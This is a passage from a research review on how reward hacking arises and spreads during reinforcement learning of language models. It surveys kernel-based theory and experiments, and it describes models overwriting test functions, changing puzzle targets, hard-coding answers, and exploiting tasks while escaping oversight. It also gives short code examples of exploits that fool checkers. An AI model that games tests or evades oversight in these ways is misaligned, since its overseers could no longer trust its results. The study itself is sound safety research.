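A complete chain of rewarded steps is by far the fastest route to an exploit, so where one exists, it explains the exploit's spread better than transfer does. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) cites evidence that dense rewards, which give credit for partial progress, can make unlikely behaviors learnable where all-or-nothing rewards fail. Chains and transfer can also combine, with transfer making up for a step that earns no reward.

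Training on math problems can test whether rewards on some prompts make rare successes on others more likely. A problem on which every rollout fails contributes nothing to the update, so any real improvement on it must come from training on other problems. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked such problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of 1,024. In the better of two continuations from the same checkpoint, an average of 120 training problems went from no correct answers in 64 attempts to at least one.

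However, 116 problems changed in the opposite direction. Luck in sampling would produce roughly equal numbers in each direction, so these counts show almost no net improvement. On a separate benchmark of hard problems, 12 became solvable and about 5 stopped being solvable, which is weak evidence of a real gain. The behavior here is also correct mathematics, and correct solutions to different problems may have more in common than two exploits do.

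### The gradient kernel

A real language model has no hand-written list of features, but the gradient of an output's log-probability can play the same role. This gradient records how much the log-probability would change if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. Write g(x, y) for the gradient of output y on prompt x. After a small update on that output with advantage A, the log-probability of any other output y′ on prompt x′ changes by approximately

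Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η · A · g(x′, y′) · g(x, y)

In the small model, the gradient for strategy s is exactly f(s) − f̄, so this is the same calculation. Researchers call the table of such dot products a neural tangent kernel and use it to measure similarity. Two outputs are similar in this sense if the same changes to the parameters make both more likely.

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this idea to explain how training on one example changes a language model's predictions on others. They hypothesize that this effect can cause some hallucinations. A model fine-tuned on the answer to question B may use phrases or facts from that answer to respond to question A, because the update for B also made them more likely in responses to A.

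Ren (2025) gives the full derivation in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. The effect of training on one example on the model's prediction for another is a product of three factors: the gap between prediction and target on the training example, the kernel linking the two examples, and an adjustment for what the model already predicts on the second. In Ren's illustration, training a network on a handwritten 4 made it more likely to answer "4" when shown a 9, but had almost no effect when it was shown a 0. In reinforcement learning, the advantage multiplies this product, so a negative advantage reverses the effect.

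The kernel is a dot product, so the overlap between A and B is the same in either order, and *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a symmetry result for one-step influence. The share c is the untrained behavior's gain as a fraction of the trained behavior's gain. It can still be larger when training on A than when training on B, because c divides the overlap by the size of the trained behavior's own features, which can differ between the two.

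Several researchers have since applied such kernels to reinforcement learning. *TraPO* (2025) derives how a GRPO update on one question changes the log-probability of a whole response to another. It assumes that correct responses to different questions have aligned gradients, that incorrect ones do too, and that correct and incorrect responses are nearly unrelated. An exploit does not fit these assumptions easily, because the scorer counts it as correct although it may have more in common with incorrect responses. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) instead estimates cross-prompt effects, expressed as shifts in log-odds, from the outcomes of training runs.

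*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) splits the kernel into two parts, and the split suggests that some transfer depends little on meaning. One part depends only on how similar the model's final internal vectors are in the two contexts. These vectors are often similar even for unrelated text. Across distinct samples, the average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When the vectors point in broadly the same direction, this part of the kernel boosts the rewarded token most, whatever the context. Rewarding a lookup table written with `if` statements would then make the word `if` somewhat more likely almost everywhere, without making any other exploit more likely.

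The other part of the kernel depends on how the internal vectors respond to training, and it can make finer distinctions. If the model represents lookup tables and score overwriting as versions of one idea, the effect should appear in this part. So a large kernel value between two exploits is not enough to establish conceptual closeness. A researcher would also need to compare it with the value for unrelated text of a similar form.

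### What the small model leaves out

The worked example put the two behaviors on different prompts. When both are available on the same prompt, they compete for probability. Suppose the lookup table again rises from 5% to 95%, so honest work falls from 95% to 5%. If half the gain carries over to the exploit, its odds against honest work rise 19-fold, but honest work is now 19 times rarer, so the exploit's probability does not change. With full transfer, the exploit's probability rises 19-fold instead of 361-fold, and with no transfer it falls 19-fold.

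Sampling the exploit would also do little to reinforce it, because most rollouts in its group would already have the maximum reward. Transfer is more dangerous when the familiar cheat works on most prompts but fails on a few, and the rarer exploit is the only way to earn reward on those few.

The share c can be negative, and penalties spread just as rewards do. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) took math questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly, made a single GRPO update on each question starting from the original model, and measured the change in the correct answers' log-likelihood. For many questions the log-likelihood barely rose, and for some it fell. Without the penalties on wrong answers, it often rose several times as much. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have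 wrong answers that were nearly right, so penalizing them also penalized steps that the correct answers shared. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which analyzes models that use tools, finds that this effect is larger when the internal representations of right and wrong responses are more similar.

Penalizing failed exploits could make successful ones less likely in the same way. An attempt with four of the five required commands earns nothing, so training penalizes it if other rollouts in its group succeed. This could be one reason the rate of rewarded cheating stayed level in Anthropic's coding environments. It doesn't happen on problems where every rollout fails, because none of them has a negative advantage.

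The training data alone is not enough to predict whether rewarding one behavior will make another more or less likely. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model and a Gemma model, trained by reinforcement learning on the same math data, moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. The same two exploits might therefore reinforce each other in one model but not in another.

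A neural network's gradients change as its parameters do, so c may change during training. For supervised training, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) found that a kernel computed at the start could often describe the course of prompt-based fine-tuning across 14 language tasks. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) treats the kernel as nearly constant in reinforcement learning as well. Ren assumes only that the ranking of influences stays fairly stable. In the digit experiment, the kernel's size changed a lot while that ranking mostly held. A stable ranking would be enough to identify which exploits are closest to a rewarded behavior, but not to predict whether one of them will rise 19-fold or 361-fold.

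*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for stability during reinforcement learning. In 13 setups, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, most weights and most token log-probabilities moved in nearly straight lines over training. A straight line typically accounted for more than 70% of the variation. Wang, Liu and colleagues also prove that, if the gradients change little, GRPO keeps updating the weights in roughly one fixed direction, the average gradient of the responses that succeeded at the start.

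A one-in-a-million exploit contributes almost nothing to that average. Early in training, the change in its probability therefore depends on how closely its gradient aligns with the gradients of common successes, as in the small model. But the tokens that Wang and colleagues tracked came from reasoning the original model had written, so the finding may not extend to outputs that model almost never produces. The linear trend must also end once an exploit starts earning reward and its frequency rises sharply.

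Many training setups subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). With rewards of 0 and 1, an exploit can therefore gain at most 1/β in log-odds over a failed honest attempt. A β above about 0.11 would keep the one-in-a-million exploit below 1% under that policy.

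In practice, weights are often far smaller. Deng and colleagues used 0.001 by default in *SimHack*, which would allow a gain of 1,000 units, and *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) sets the weight to zero. A stronger penalty could also help keep c stable, because *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that holding a model near its pretrained state keeps fine-tuning close to fixed-kernel behavior.

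Even a strong KL penalty does little to prevent the transfer itself. Raising the exploit's probability from 1 to 361 in a million adds only about 0.002 to the KL divergence on its prompt, because KL divergence weights each output by its current probability. The penalty can reduce the transfer indirectly by limiting how far the rewarded neighbor's probability rises, but it barely discourages the exploit directly until the exploit is already common.

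## Training runs in which a rare exploit took over

Several research groups have watched an exploit go from very rare to dominant during reinforcement learning. These runs support the closeness argument only if direct reward cannot explain them. A rough check is to multiply the exploit's starting rate by the number of rollouts before it took over. If the result is well above one, training probably sampled and rewarded the exploit early, and direct reward alone could explain its spread.

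### Rewarding a hidden word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) used an exploit so simple that a program can detect it perfectly. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a higher reward for stories containing a particular word, which did not appear in the prompt. Each word had its own run of 100 steps, with 128 rollouts per step. The last column below is the starting rate multiplied by the number of rollouts.

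| Hidden word | Starting rate | Steps until half the stories used it | Expected uses by then at the starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (48% at step 100) | 20 by step 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 26 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 36 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 110 |

Every word would have appeared at least about 20 times even if its rate had never risen, so direct reward is enough to explain all five results. Prime Intellect concludes that models learn rare hacks slowly rather than never, and that no level of rarity is safe. The experiment supports this only for rates down to roughly one in 600, and that figure is uncertain. The starting rates all match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared in only one story before training, and one appearance is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

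The starting rate predicted how quickly a word took over. Above about 1%, each doubling of the rate shortened the takeover by three to five steps. Below 1% the relationship flattened, which Prime Intellect attributes to an early search phase that takes up most of the time. But the starting rates for "copper" and "ocean" are probably based on two and three appearances respectively, too few to tell which word was actually more common.

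The researchers also chose words that varied in how well they suit a forest story. "Copper" fits easily, in phrases such as "copper key", and rewarding it barely changed how often the model used the other tracked words. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the rates of nine other words by more than five percentage points, including a 20-point rise in "iron", because the model began writing a different kind of story. "Copper" spread in less than half the time "Tuesday" took, despite a similar measured starting rate. This could be because "copper" is closer to the topic, or because the true starting rate for "Tuesday" was far below one in 640.

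An exploit spreads faster when the model can gain little reward from honest work. This happened in other runs, where the hidden word was always "silver" and the model also earned reward for following writing rules. "Silver" took over after 38 steps when the model got credit only for satisfying every rule at once, which it almost never managed. It took over after 77 steps when the model earned partial credit on seven rules and could gradually improve.

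Mentioning a related idea may also have helped the exploit take off. "Silver" took off at step 64 with no extra instruction, and at step 41 with an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colors, perhaps because the instruction made the model more likely to write about them. But permission to optimize for any scoring pattern, which doesn't mention metals, also led to an earlier takeoff, at step 51. In a 3B model, the ban again moved takeoff earlier, from step 66 to step 53, but with permission the exploit did not take off within 100 steps.

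### Overwriting the test function

A more realistic loophole appears in coding problems whose prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution, but does not show that function. If the submission defines its own `run_tests()`, the scorer runs that version. For a problem that asks for a function called `median`, a submission could include this:

```python
def run_tests():
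    print(median([3, 1, 2]))
```

This prints an answer without checking it, so any program that runs will pass.

Before training with this loophole, Qwen3-4B overwrote the function, or tried to, in about 0.09% of its outputs. With 256 rollouts per step, hacks overtook correct solutions after 80 to 100 steps, or about 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts. At the starting rate, that many rollouts would contain 18 to 23 attempts. Not every attempt would succeed, but the model was probably rewarded several times for overwriting the function before the behavior became common. Direct reward could therefore have started the increase in hacks.

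These runs show that reward on one problem affects the model's behavior on others. Training used 992 problems, 16 per step, so by step 100 each problem had come up only once or twice. By then the model was overwriting the tests on many problems where it had never been rewarded for doing so. But this is transfer of a single exploit between prompts, not transfer between different behaviors.

In one variation that comes closer to testing that, an exact check identified every successful hack and excluded it from the update, so hacks never earned direct reward. After training, the model still hacked in 0.9% of its test outputs, compared with almost none before. Training had continued to reward correct solutions that also defined their own test function, and these had become more common. Rewarding these solutions seems to have raised the hacking rate, though far less than rewarding hacks directly,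 which brought it to 79%. But the text of such a solution is also nearly identical to that of a hack, so closeness in text explains the rise just as well as closeness in concept.

Counting only successful hacks can understate how often a model attempts an exploit. *From Rebound to Remedy* gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, a loophole that let them rewrite the tests. The models tried this in many rollouts from the first step, but in most of those attempts they wrote real assertions that their own solutions failed. After about ten steps they shifted to honest attempts, which seldom worked on medium and hard problems. After about step 25, or 6,400 rollouts, they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements in place of assertions, and this soon dominated. The same three phases appeared with all five random seeds in both models.

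The models in these runs could already come up with the exploit and would attempt it, but at first they could not carry it out. Researchers could therefore infer little from a low rate of successful hacks about how close the exploit was. The takeover also depended on how much reward the models earned from honest solutions. It came sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions per step could contribute to the update. Given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking.

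### Simulating how an exploit spreads

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs on coding problems, with more than 19 million rollouts from Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the runs used the overwriting loophole. Twenty used a loophole that rewards special-casing. In those runs, the model is prompted to write minimal code that passes the examples shown, and a program earns full reward even if it passes only those examples. The researchers define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack.

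Their simulator, SimHack, predicts the onset without running the training. For each prompt it keeps track of the probabilities of three outcomes: correct, hack and other. At each simulated step it samples a batch of outcomes and then updates the probabilities:

S₍ₜ₊₁₎ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ)

Here Sₜ is the table of probabilities at step t, Bₜ is the sampled batch, and ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The multiplicative term α strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has on a prompt. The additive term β can introduce a behavior on a prompt where it was almost absent. Both terms depend on the whole batch, so rewarding a hack on one prompt can change behavior on another.

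In practice SimHack applies this rule on a logarithmic scale. Let Δ be the amount by which training has raised the log of the ratio between hacks and "other" outcomes on some prompt. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

Δ₍ₜ₊₁₎ = (1 + ηA) Δₜ + ηb

where η scales with the learning rate, and A and b come from the batch. Each correct or hacking rollout contributes to A and b in proportion to its advantage, multiplied by a learned measure of how strongly its prompt influences the target prompt. Since Δ starts at zero, A has nothing to multiply at first, and the additive term b must make the first change on every prompt.

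If ηb is 0.1 at every step and there is no multiplicative term, Δ reaches 3 after 30 steps, which makes hacks about 20 times more likely relative to "other" outcomes. If ηA is also 0.02, Δ reaches about 4.1, which makes them 58 times more likely. Rewards on other prompts can raise the odds of a hack in this way even on a prompt whose own rollouts have never contained one.

After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, the researchers used it to forecast the onset of hacking in the 4B model under eight training recipes not used in the fitting. A recipe includes the order of problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts. The forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Predicting the median of five real runs from the median of five others with the same recipe gave an average error of 23.5%, so chance plays a large part in when hacking takes over.

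The accurate forecasts suggest that cross-prompt effects are regular enough to learn from small models. But SimHack puts all hacks in an environment into one category. It estimates how overwriting tests on one problem affects overwriting tests on another, so it cannot show whether rewarding one exploit encourages a different one.

### What determines the onset

Deng and colleagues found that the initial hacking rate does not determine the onset of hacking. One policy that hacked more before training took substantially longer to reach onset than another that hacked less. The training recipe also affected onset when the starting policy was the same. They used SimHack to choose four problem orderings, which delayed onset in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orderings. Putting easy problems first tended to make onset earlier, possibly because the hard problems were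 then grouped later in training, when few honest solutions could compete with the hack.

This fits with Prime Intellect's finding that the starting rate is informative. In the forest experiment, only the word changed, while the model and training settings stayed the same. Deng and colleagues, by contrast, compared different policies and recipes. A higher starting rate can give an exploit an advantage when conditions are equal without deciding the outcome when they differ. The "silver" runs show how much the honest task can matter.

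More rollouts per prompt also brought the onset forward, in experiments with 16 to 64 per prompt. Deng and colleagues suggest that larger groups are more likely to contain a rare hack for training to reinforce. The GRPO algorithm that they used gives a further reason. Suppose a group of N rollouts contains one hack and all the others earn the same lower score. After GRPO divides by the spread of scores, the hack's advantage is √(N − 1), and its average contribution to the group's update is √(N − 1)/N. For a very small hacking probability p, the chance of getting one hack in the group is about Np. The expected contribution is therefore about

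Np · √(N − 1)/N = p√(N − 1)

Increasing the group size from 16 to 64 rollouts roughly doubles the average size of the update for a rare hack, but has almost no effect for a behavior that succeeds half the time. Larger groups should therefore help much less if the main obstacle is slow transfer from a similar, more common behavior. The earlier onset of hacking with larger groups fits better with direct reward for rare hacks, although larger groups also make updates less noisy, which could speed up either process.

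In the special-casing environment, clear hardcoding came to dominate even though it was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong code that happened to pass the visible examples. Direct reward can explain this, though it also looks like evidence that something besides frequency mattered. Suppose 60% of rollouts are honest but wrong programs, of which one in 20 passes the examples by luck, and another 0.5% are lookup tables, which always pass. Lucky programs then outnumber lookup tables by six to one, but for every lucky program, 19 similar ones fail. Training therefore penalizes that general approach far more often than it rewards it, while rewarding nearly every lookup table.

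A lookup table works on almost any problem with visible answers, so rewards for lookup tables on different problems can reinforce the same strategy. This could widen the gap, because the mistakes that let a wrong program pass usually depend on the particular problem. SimHack cannot measure this effect because it counts lucky wrong programs as "other" outcomes, which have no influence in the simulator even though they earn full reward.

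The researchers also ranked prompts by how much rewarding a hack on each one increased hacking on the others. An example rollout from the top prompt, a grid-coloring problem, returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. The example rollouts from the next two prompts had no stored answers. One returned its input almost unchanged, and the other reversed some strings. So the behavior that spread between prompts may have been a general tendency to write short code that fits the problem's examples.

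### Eight models and two ways to cheat

In the *Countdown-Code* puzzles, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returns one file with the numbers, the target and its answer, and another with the test. Besides overriding the test, it can therefore cheat by changing the numbers or the target to fit an answer it already has.

Only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at solving the puzzles. Each model went through 4,000 puzzles five times, with eight rollouts per puzzle each time, for a total of about 160,000 rollouts. Changing a test so that it always passes is not an obscure idea, so these six models count against any version of the closeness argument in which knowing about an exploit is enough for a model to learn to use it in training. However, they could also earn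 reward honestly, so the exploit had less of an advantage.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on 15,599 puzzle solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The fine-tuned models' hacking rate was still near zero when reinforcement learning began. It then rose to between 80% and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to hack when the researchers removed the cheating solutions from its fine-tuning data.

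Even at a rate "near zero", the model here could cheat often enough for training to reward cheating directly. A model that copied its training data faithfully would cheat about 1.2% of the time. With 256 rollouts per step, it would produce about three hacks per step and 300 in the first 100 steps. A model that cheated a tenth as often would still produce about 30. On a graph that runs from 0% to 100%, both rates would look almost flat at the start.

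Another experiment in *Countdown-Code* supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned three models of about 3 billion parameters on datasets of 2,000 solutions, with 5%, 10% or 20% cheating solutions. The models trained on the 5% dataset were always the slowest to start hacking. Llama 3.2 3B, whose hacking rate had stayed below 20% after training on the larger dataset, reached about 80% with all three proportions. The 5% dataset contained only 100 cheating solutions, fewer than the larger dataset, so the proportion seems to have mattered more than the number. We would expect this if fine-tuning mainly set how often the model would sample the exploit.

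Fine-tuning also influenced which exploit the models learned. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which received reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, changed the target instead and never rewrote the test in its final evaluation. In one puzzle, it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. After several failed attempts, it settled on 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and wrote 175 as the target.

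Changing the target is a small departure from an honest failure, since a model that has computed 175 only has to change one number to pass. Ordinary sampling could easily produce this exploit by accident. Rewriting the test takes a different kind of edit, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did not adopt it, although it came to change the target in about 60% of its outputs. This is only weak evidence against transfer between two exploits with the same purpose, because both were available on the same puzzles, and once changing the target earned full reward, rewriting the test could not earn more. The two models also differ in size, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole contrast.

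The best evidence for transfer in *Countdown-Code* is that the models hard-coded answers more often on ordinary programming problems, an exploit they had not learned from the puzzles. Three models attempted problems from the HumanEval set, with up to three of the tests for each problem shown to them. The cheating rate rose from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B it was still only 3% after fine-tuning but reached 17% after reinforcement learning, so the demonstrations alone do not account for the increase. On a harder set of coding problems, the final rates were between 10% and 14%.

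Training never rewarded hard-coded answers to the HumanEval tests, so direct reward cannot explain these increases, but they could have other explanations. The prompts for the two tasks had nearly the same wording, and both told the model that it would earn reward only if the test passed. The cheating rate is also a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests, so it can rise when honest ability falls. If a model produced two hard-coded passes and 48 honest ones, its cheating rate would be 4%. If training reduced the honest passes to three, the rate would be 40% with no increase in cheating. And a starting rate of 3% or 4% is already noticeable, so the result shows a tendency spreading, but not that such spread can make a one-in-a-million exploit likely enough for training to find.

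### Unequal closeness or unequal probabilities

After fine-tuning on the same data, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B both started with hacking rates near zero, but only the Qwen model learned to hack. Rewriting the test may have been conceptually closer to what the Qwen model already did. Alternatively, the two starting rates may have been tiny but very different. If one model hacked once in 1,000 rollouts and the other once in a million, the first would hack about 26 times in the first 100 steps, and the second probably not at all. A small evaluation before training would show no difference between them.

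Llama 3.1 8B can learn exploits. Hu and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, in one setting with a prompt that described three exploits and in another after training on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described them. In both settings it learned to end the test program early. The problems were so hard that it earned almost no reward by solving them, whereas it could earn more reward on the Countdown puzzles by getting better at solving them. Its resistance to the exploit on Countdown may have had more to do with this other way to earn reward than with how it represented the exploit.

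The experiment with documents resembles the closeness argument in that the model learned about the exploits before reinforcement learning made them common. The documents described the exploits and called them misaligned, and the researchers filtered mentions of them out of the instruction tuning that followed. To test whether the documents and the reinforcement learning both mattered, Hu and colleagues took solutions from models that had only one of the two and showed them to 14 other models as examples. The examples led to no hacks when they came from models with only reinforcement learning, and to almost none when they came from models with only the documents. This measure is indirect, but it suggests that neither stage alone was enough to make hacking common. It does not show that the documents worked by making the exploits conceptually close to something the model was rewarded for. They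 may simply have raised the exploits' behavioral probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, after which direct reward could make them common.

Setting the starting rates experimentally helps to separate the two explanations. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) does this for exploits that fool a language model acting as a judge, such as answering a question with just the words "Thought process:". Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each policy on examples in which each of 14 families of such answers made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the total. They rotated these shares across three versions of the experiment so that each family had each share once. This meant that a difference between two families could not be simply the result of one always having a higher starting rate.

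The study found that 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one training run, were enough to find every family that could win. This favors direct reward, since every winner was common enough to appear in a modest sample. But the lowest share was 0.3%, which would give about 12 examples in 4,000 samples, so we can infer little from this result about exploits that are invisible at the start.

A sharper test would start two exploits at the same low rate, exclude successful uses of both from the updates, and reward a third behavior that is conceptually close to only one of them. If only the closer exploit became more common, neither direct reward nor unequal starting rates could explain the difference.

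## Transfer to exploits that were never trained on

The closest existing experiments train a model on some exploits and then test it on held-out ones, which the training neither demonstrated nor rewarded. If a held-out exploit becomes more common, direct reward cannot explain the increase, so the result supports the third premise of the closeness argument, that training on one behavior also strengthens others that share its representation. But held-out exploits often share more than an idea with the trained ones. Their prompts may have the same layout, for example, and the model could have learned only how to respond to prompts of that kind.

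### Thirteen exploit types for training, thirteen for testing

In EleutherAI's coding problems, each of the 26 types of exploit has its own flawed checker. A secure checker grades the same programs, and a program that passes only the flawed checker counts as a probable exploit. The easiest type requires a particular string in a comment. In one of the harder types, the checker gives the program an input and then computes the expected answer from that same input, which the program can change in between. The following example shows how this might look for a problem about medians.

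```python
def median(xs):
    xs[:] = [1]
    return 1
```

The function replaces the contents of the list with a single 1. If the checker then computes the median of that list, it also gets 1, and the program passes. This code has almost nothing in common with a string in a comment, so similar wording could hardly explain transfer between two exploits like these.

The researchers fine-tuned several models for ten passes on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the held-out ones. When the prompt did not ask, GPT-OSS 20B still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in less than 5%.

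GPT-OSS therefore exploited the checkers about 70% as often without a request as with one, and Qwen less than 15% as often. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, so ability does not explain the difference. But asking for exploits makes a model both think of them and choose to use them, so Qwen may have noticed the flaws and declined to exploit them, or it may not have looked for them unless asked.

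Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. There were a few exceptions. For example, both models found the exploit in which the program replaces functionality with a mock version only after fine-tuning. The overall pattern fits the closeness argument that the model already has the concept of the exploit and mainly lacks the tendency to use it.

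The problem descriptions could also explain some of the transfer. Each contains a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, that should make it possible to work out the exploit. Fine-tuning could have taught the models to look for odd details in the description and act on them, which would help with any exploit in this testbed but with few outside it. Both models could evidently follow the hints when asked, so the hints alone do not explain why only GPT-OSS followed them without being asked.

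Some of the measured exploits may also be ordinary coding errors. One type of flawed checker has too few tests, and the smaller Qwen 3 4B often passed it with buggy solutions.

### Why Qwen's slow learning matters

Prompts in reinforcement learning don't normally ask for exploits, so what training can reinforce depends on how often models use exploits without being asked. In EleutherAI's earlier reinforcement runs, on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, only telling the models to look for exploits sped up hacking. Changing the number of attempts, the mix of exploits and the training settings had little effect. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and much of the increase in measured hacking came from buggy programs that passed a weak checker.

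Qwen3-4B quickly learned to overwrite `run_tests()`, but that exploit worked on every problem, so every success reinforced the same behavior. In the testbed, which exploit works depends on the checker. Rewarding one type of exploit helps the model learn the others only if the inclination to exploit checkers spreads between types. Otherwise, training has to sample and reward each type separately, which would take much longer.

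EleutherAI suspects that this spread is weak in Qwen 3. However, it had not yet run the same reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS, and the fine-tuning comparison used a larger Qwen model than the reinforcement learning runs did.

The smaller models may also have learned slowly because they lacked skill. *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, the documentation of a model built for a later version of the testbed, also reports results for the standard Qwen3-8B. Even with a prompt that asked it to hack and described the flawed checker, Qwen3-8B succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts, compared with 15.3% for honest solutions. Training on documents about the exploits, followed by ordinary chat data, raised the exploit rate only to 2.1%. A model that usually fails even when told what to do is limited mainly by its ability to carry out the exploit, so its slow learning is weak evidence about whether exploits are close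 to one another in its representations.

### From minor to serious harm

Another fine-tuning experiment tested whether learning exploits that do little harm makes a model more likely to use ones that do serious harm. The researchers had a language model generate 8,993 tasks. Each task's prompt describes a job for an AI agent, lists the commands it can use and states exactly how it earns reward. In many tasks, the agent can earn more by doing something the prompt forbids. These forbidden actions range from sending an unauthorized phone notification to forging an eviction notice, and some are more harmful than that.

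The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 responses that earned the maximum reward on minor-harm tasks. Its rate of successful exploits on serious-harm tasks then rose from 28% to 78%. In a separate run, they trained it only on tasks without oversight, where nothing would detect and penalize an exploit. On serious-harm tasks with oversight, where an exploit succeeded only if it also escaped detection, the success rate rose from 23% to 50%.

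The increase on tasks with oversight is the more informative result, because success required a step that no training example had shown. But the prompts stated the penalties as well as the rewards, so a model that had learned to read the scoring rules and choose the highest-scoring commands would have included the extra step without any particular inclination to evade oversight.

This is generalization, since the commands and the harm differed from task to task, but it may depend heavily on the format. All the tasks had the same structure and came from the same generator, and each prompt included a statement that the model was undergoing reinforcement learning. The results therefore do not show that GPT-4.1 would exploit more in an ordinary coding task with no mention of reward in the prompt.

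Some of the fine-tuned model's training tasks offered no useful exploit, so the best response was honest. The model continued to behave honestly on many test tasks of this kind, which suggests it had learned to recognize when an exploit would help. This evidence is weaker, however, because human reviewers found that only 16 of the 25 non-exploitable tasks they checked worked as intended, compared with 22 of 25 exploitable ones.

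The smaller GPT-4.1 mini also became more willing to do serious harm, but training without oversight barely affected how often it succeeded on tasks with oversight. It may have lacked the skill to add the extra step, or its training may have generalized less, but the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Transfer under reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can train a model on exploits it would almost never produce, and it changes the model most on the least likely parts of each example. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does, so its effects might transfer differently. The 2024 expert-iteration experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which are closer to reinforcement learning, made exploits 2.6 times as common on held-out datasets.

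Yudelson and Ivanov ran a more demanding test in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, on a wide range of coding environments with loopholes, without giving them documents or examples describing the exploits. Both models learned to hack and then attempted exploits more often in held-out environments, including one where a model can cheat at chess against a strong engine.

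The increase was largest in programming tasks and in tasks where the scoring rule was obvious. In a maze task, the model could have found the scoring code in the files and gamed it. It rarely looked, but it succeeded when it did. The researchers conclude that the models learned a set of specific exploits and a mild tendency to use them. They argue that a general drive to seek reward should have produced a more even increase.

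In a held-out task about using more processors than allowed, GPT-OSS hacked more and more as training went on. It also found an exploit that the designers had not expected, which was to do long calculations in advance and reuse the results while the timer was running. But the exploits learned in training included computing answers before a timer started, so this may have been a familiar exploit in a new setting.

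Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained GPT-OSS 20B on a subset of the same environments. They then tested it on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so no correct program can pass. The prompt told the model to stop and report faulty tests, but its exploit rate still rose from 3% to 38%.

Some of the training problems had let the model see the tests and sometimes edit them, so the 35-point rise mostly shows that a familiar kind of exploit spread to new problems. The rate rose only slightly on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mainly short writing tasks that require different exploits, such as filling a thank-you note with words that the grader counts. However, the original model already exploited these tasks often, so a stronger inclination to exploit them may have had less room to raise the rate.

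### Separating inclination from ability

Reinforcement learning on code can also make a model better at programming, and this alone might raise its exploit rate. Khursheed and colleagues tested this with two versions of GPT-OSS 20B that they had trained to follow written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. They gave each version either reinforcement learning in the exploitable environments or the same amount of training on bug-fixing tasks. In the bug-fixing tasks, the software restored the original tests before grading, so editing them could not help.

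One version exploited 0.5% of the problems in Impossible-LiveCodeBench after training on the bug-fixing tasks and 52% after training on the exploitable environments. The other exploited 6.4% and 13%, respectively. Practice at ordinary coding therefore explains almost none of the increase in the first version. The smaller gap in the second is less certain because the researchers ran the bug-fixing training only once per version. They also did not run it on the original GPT-OSS 20B.

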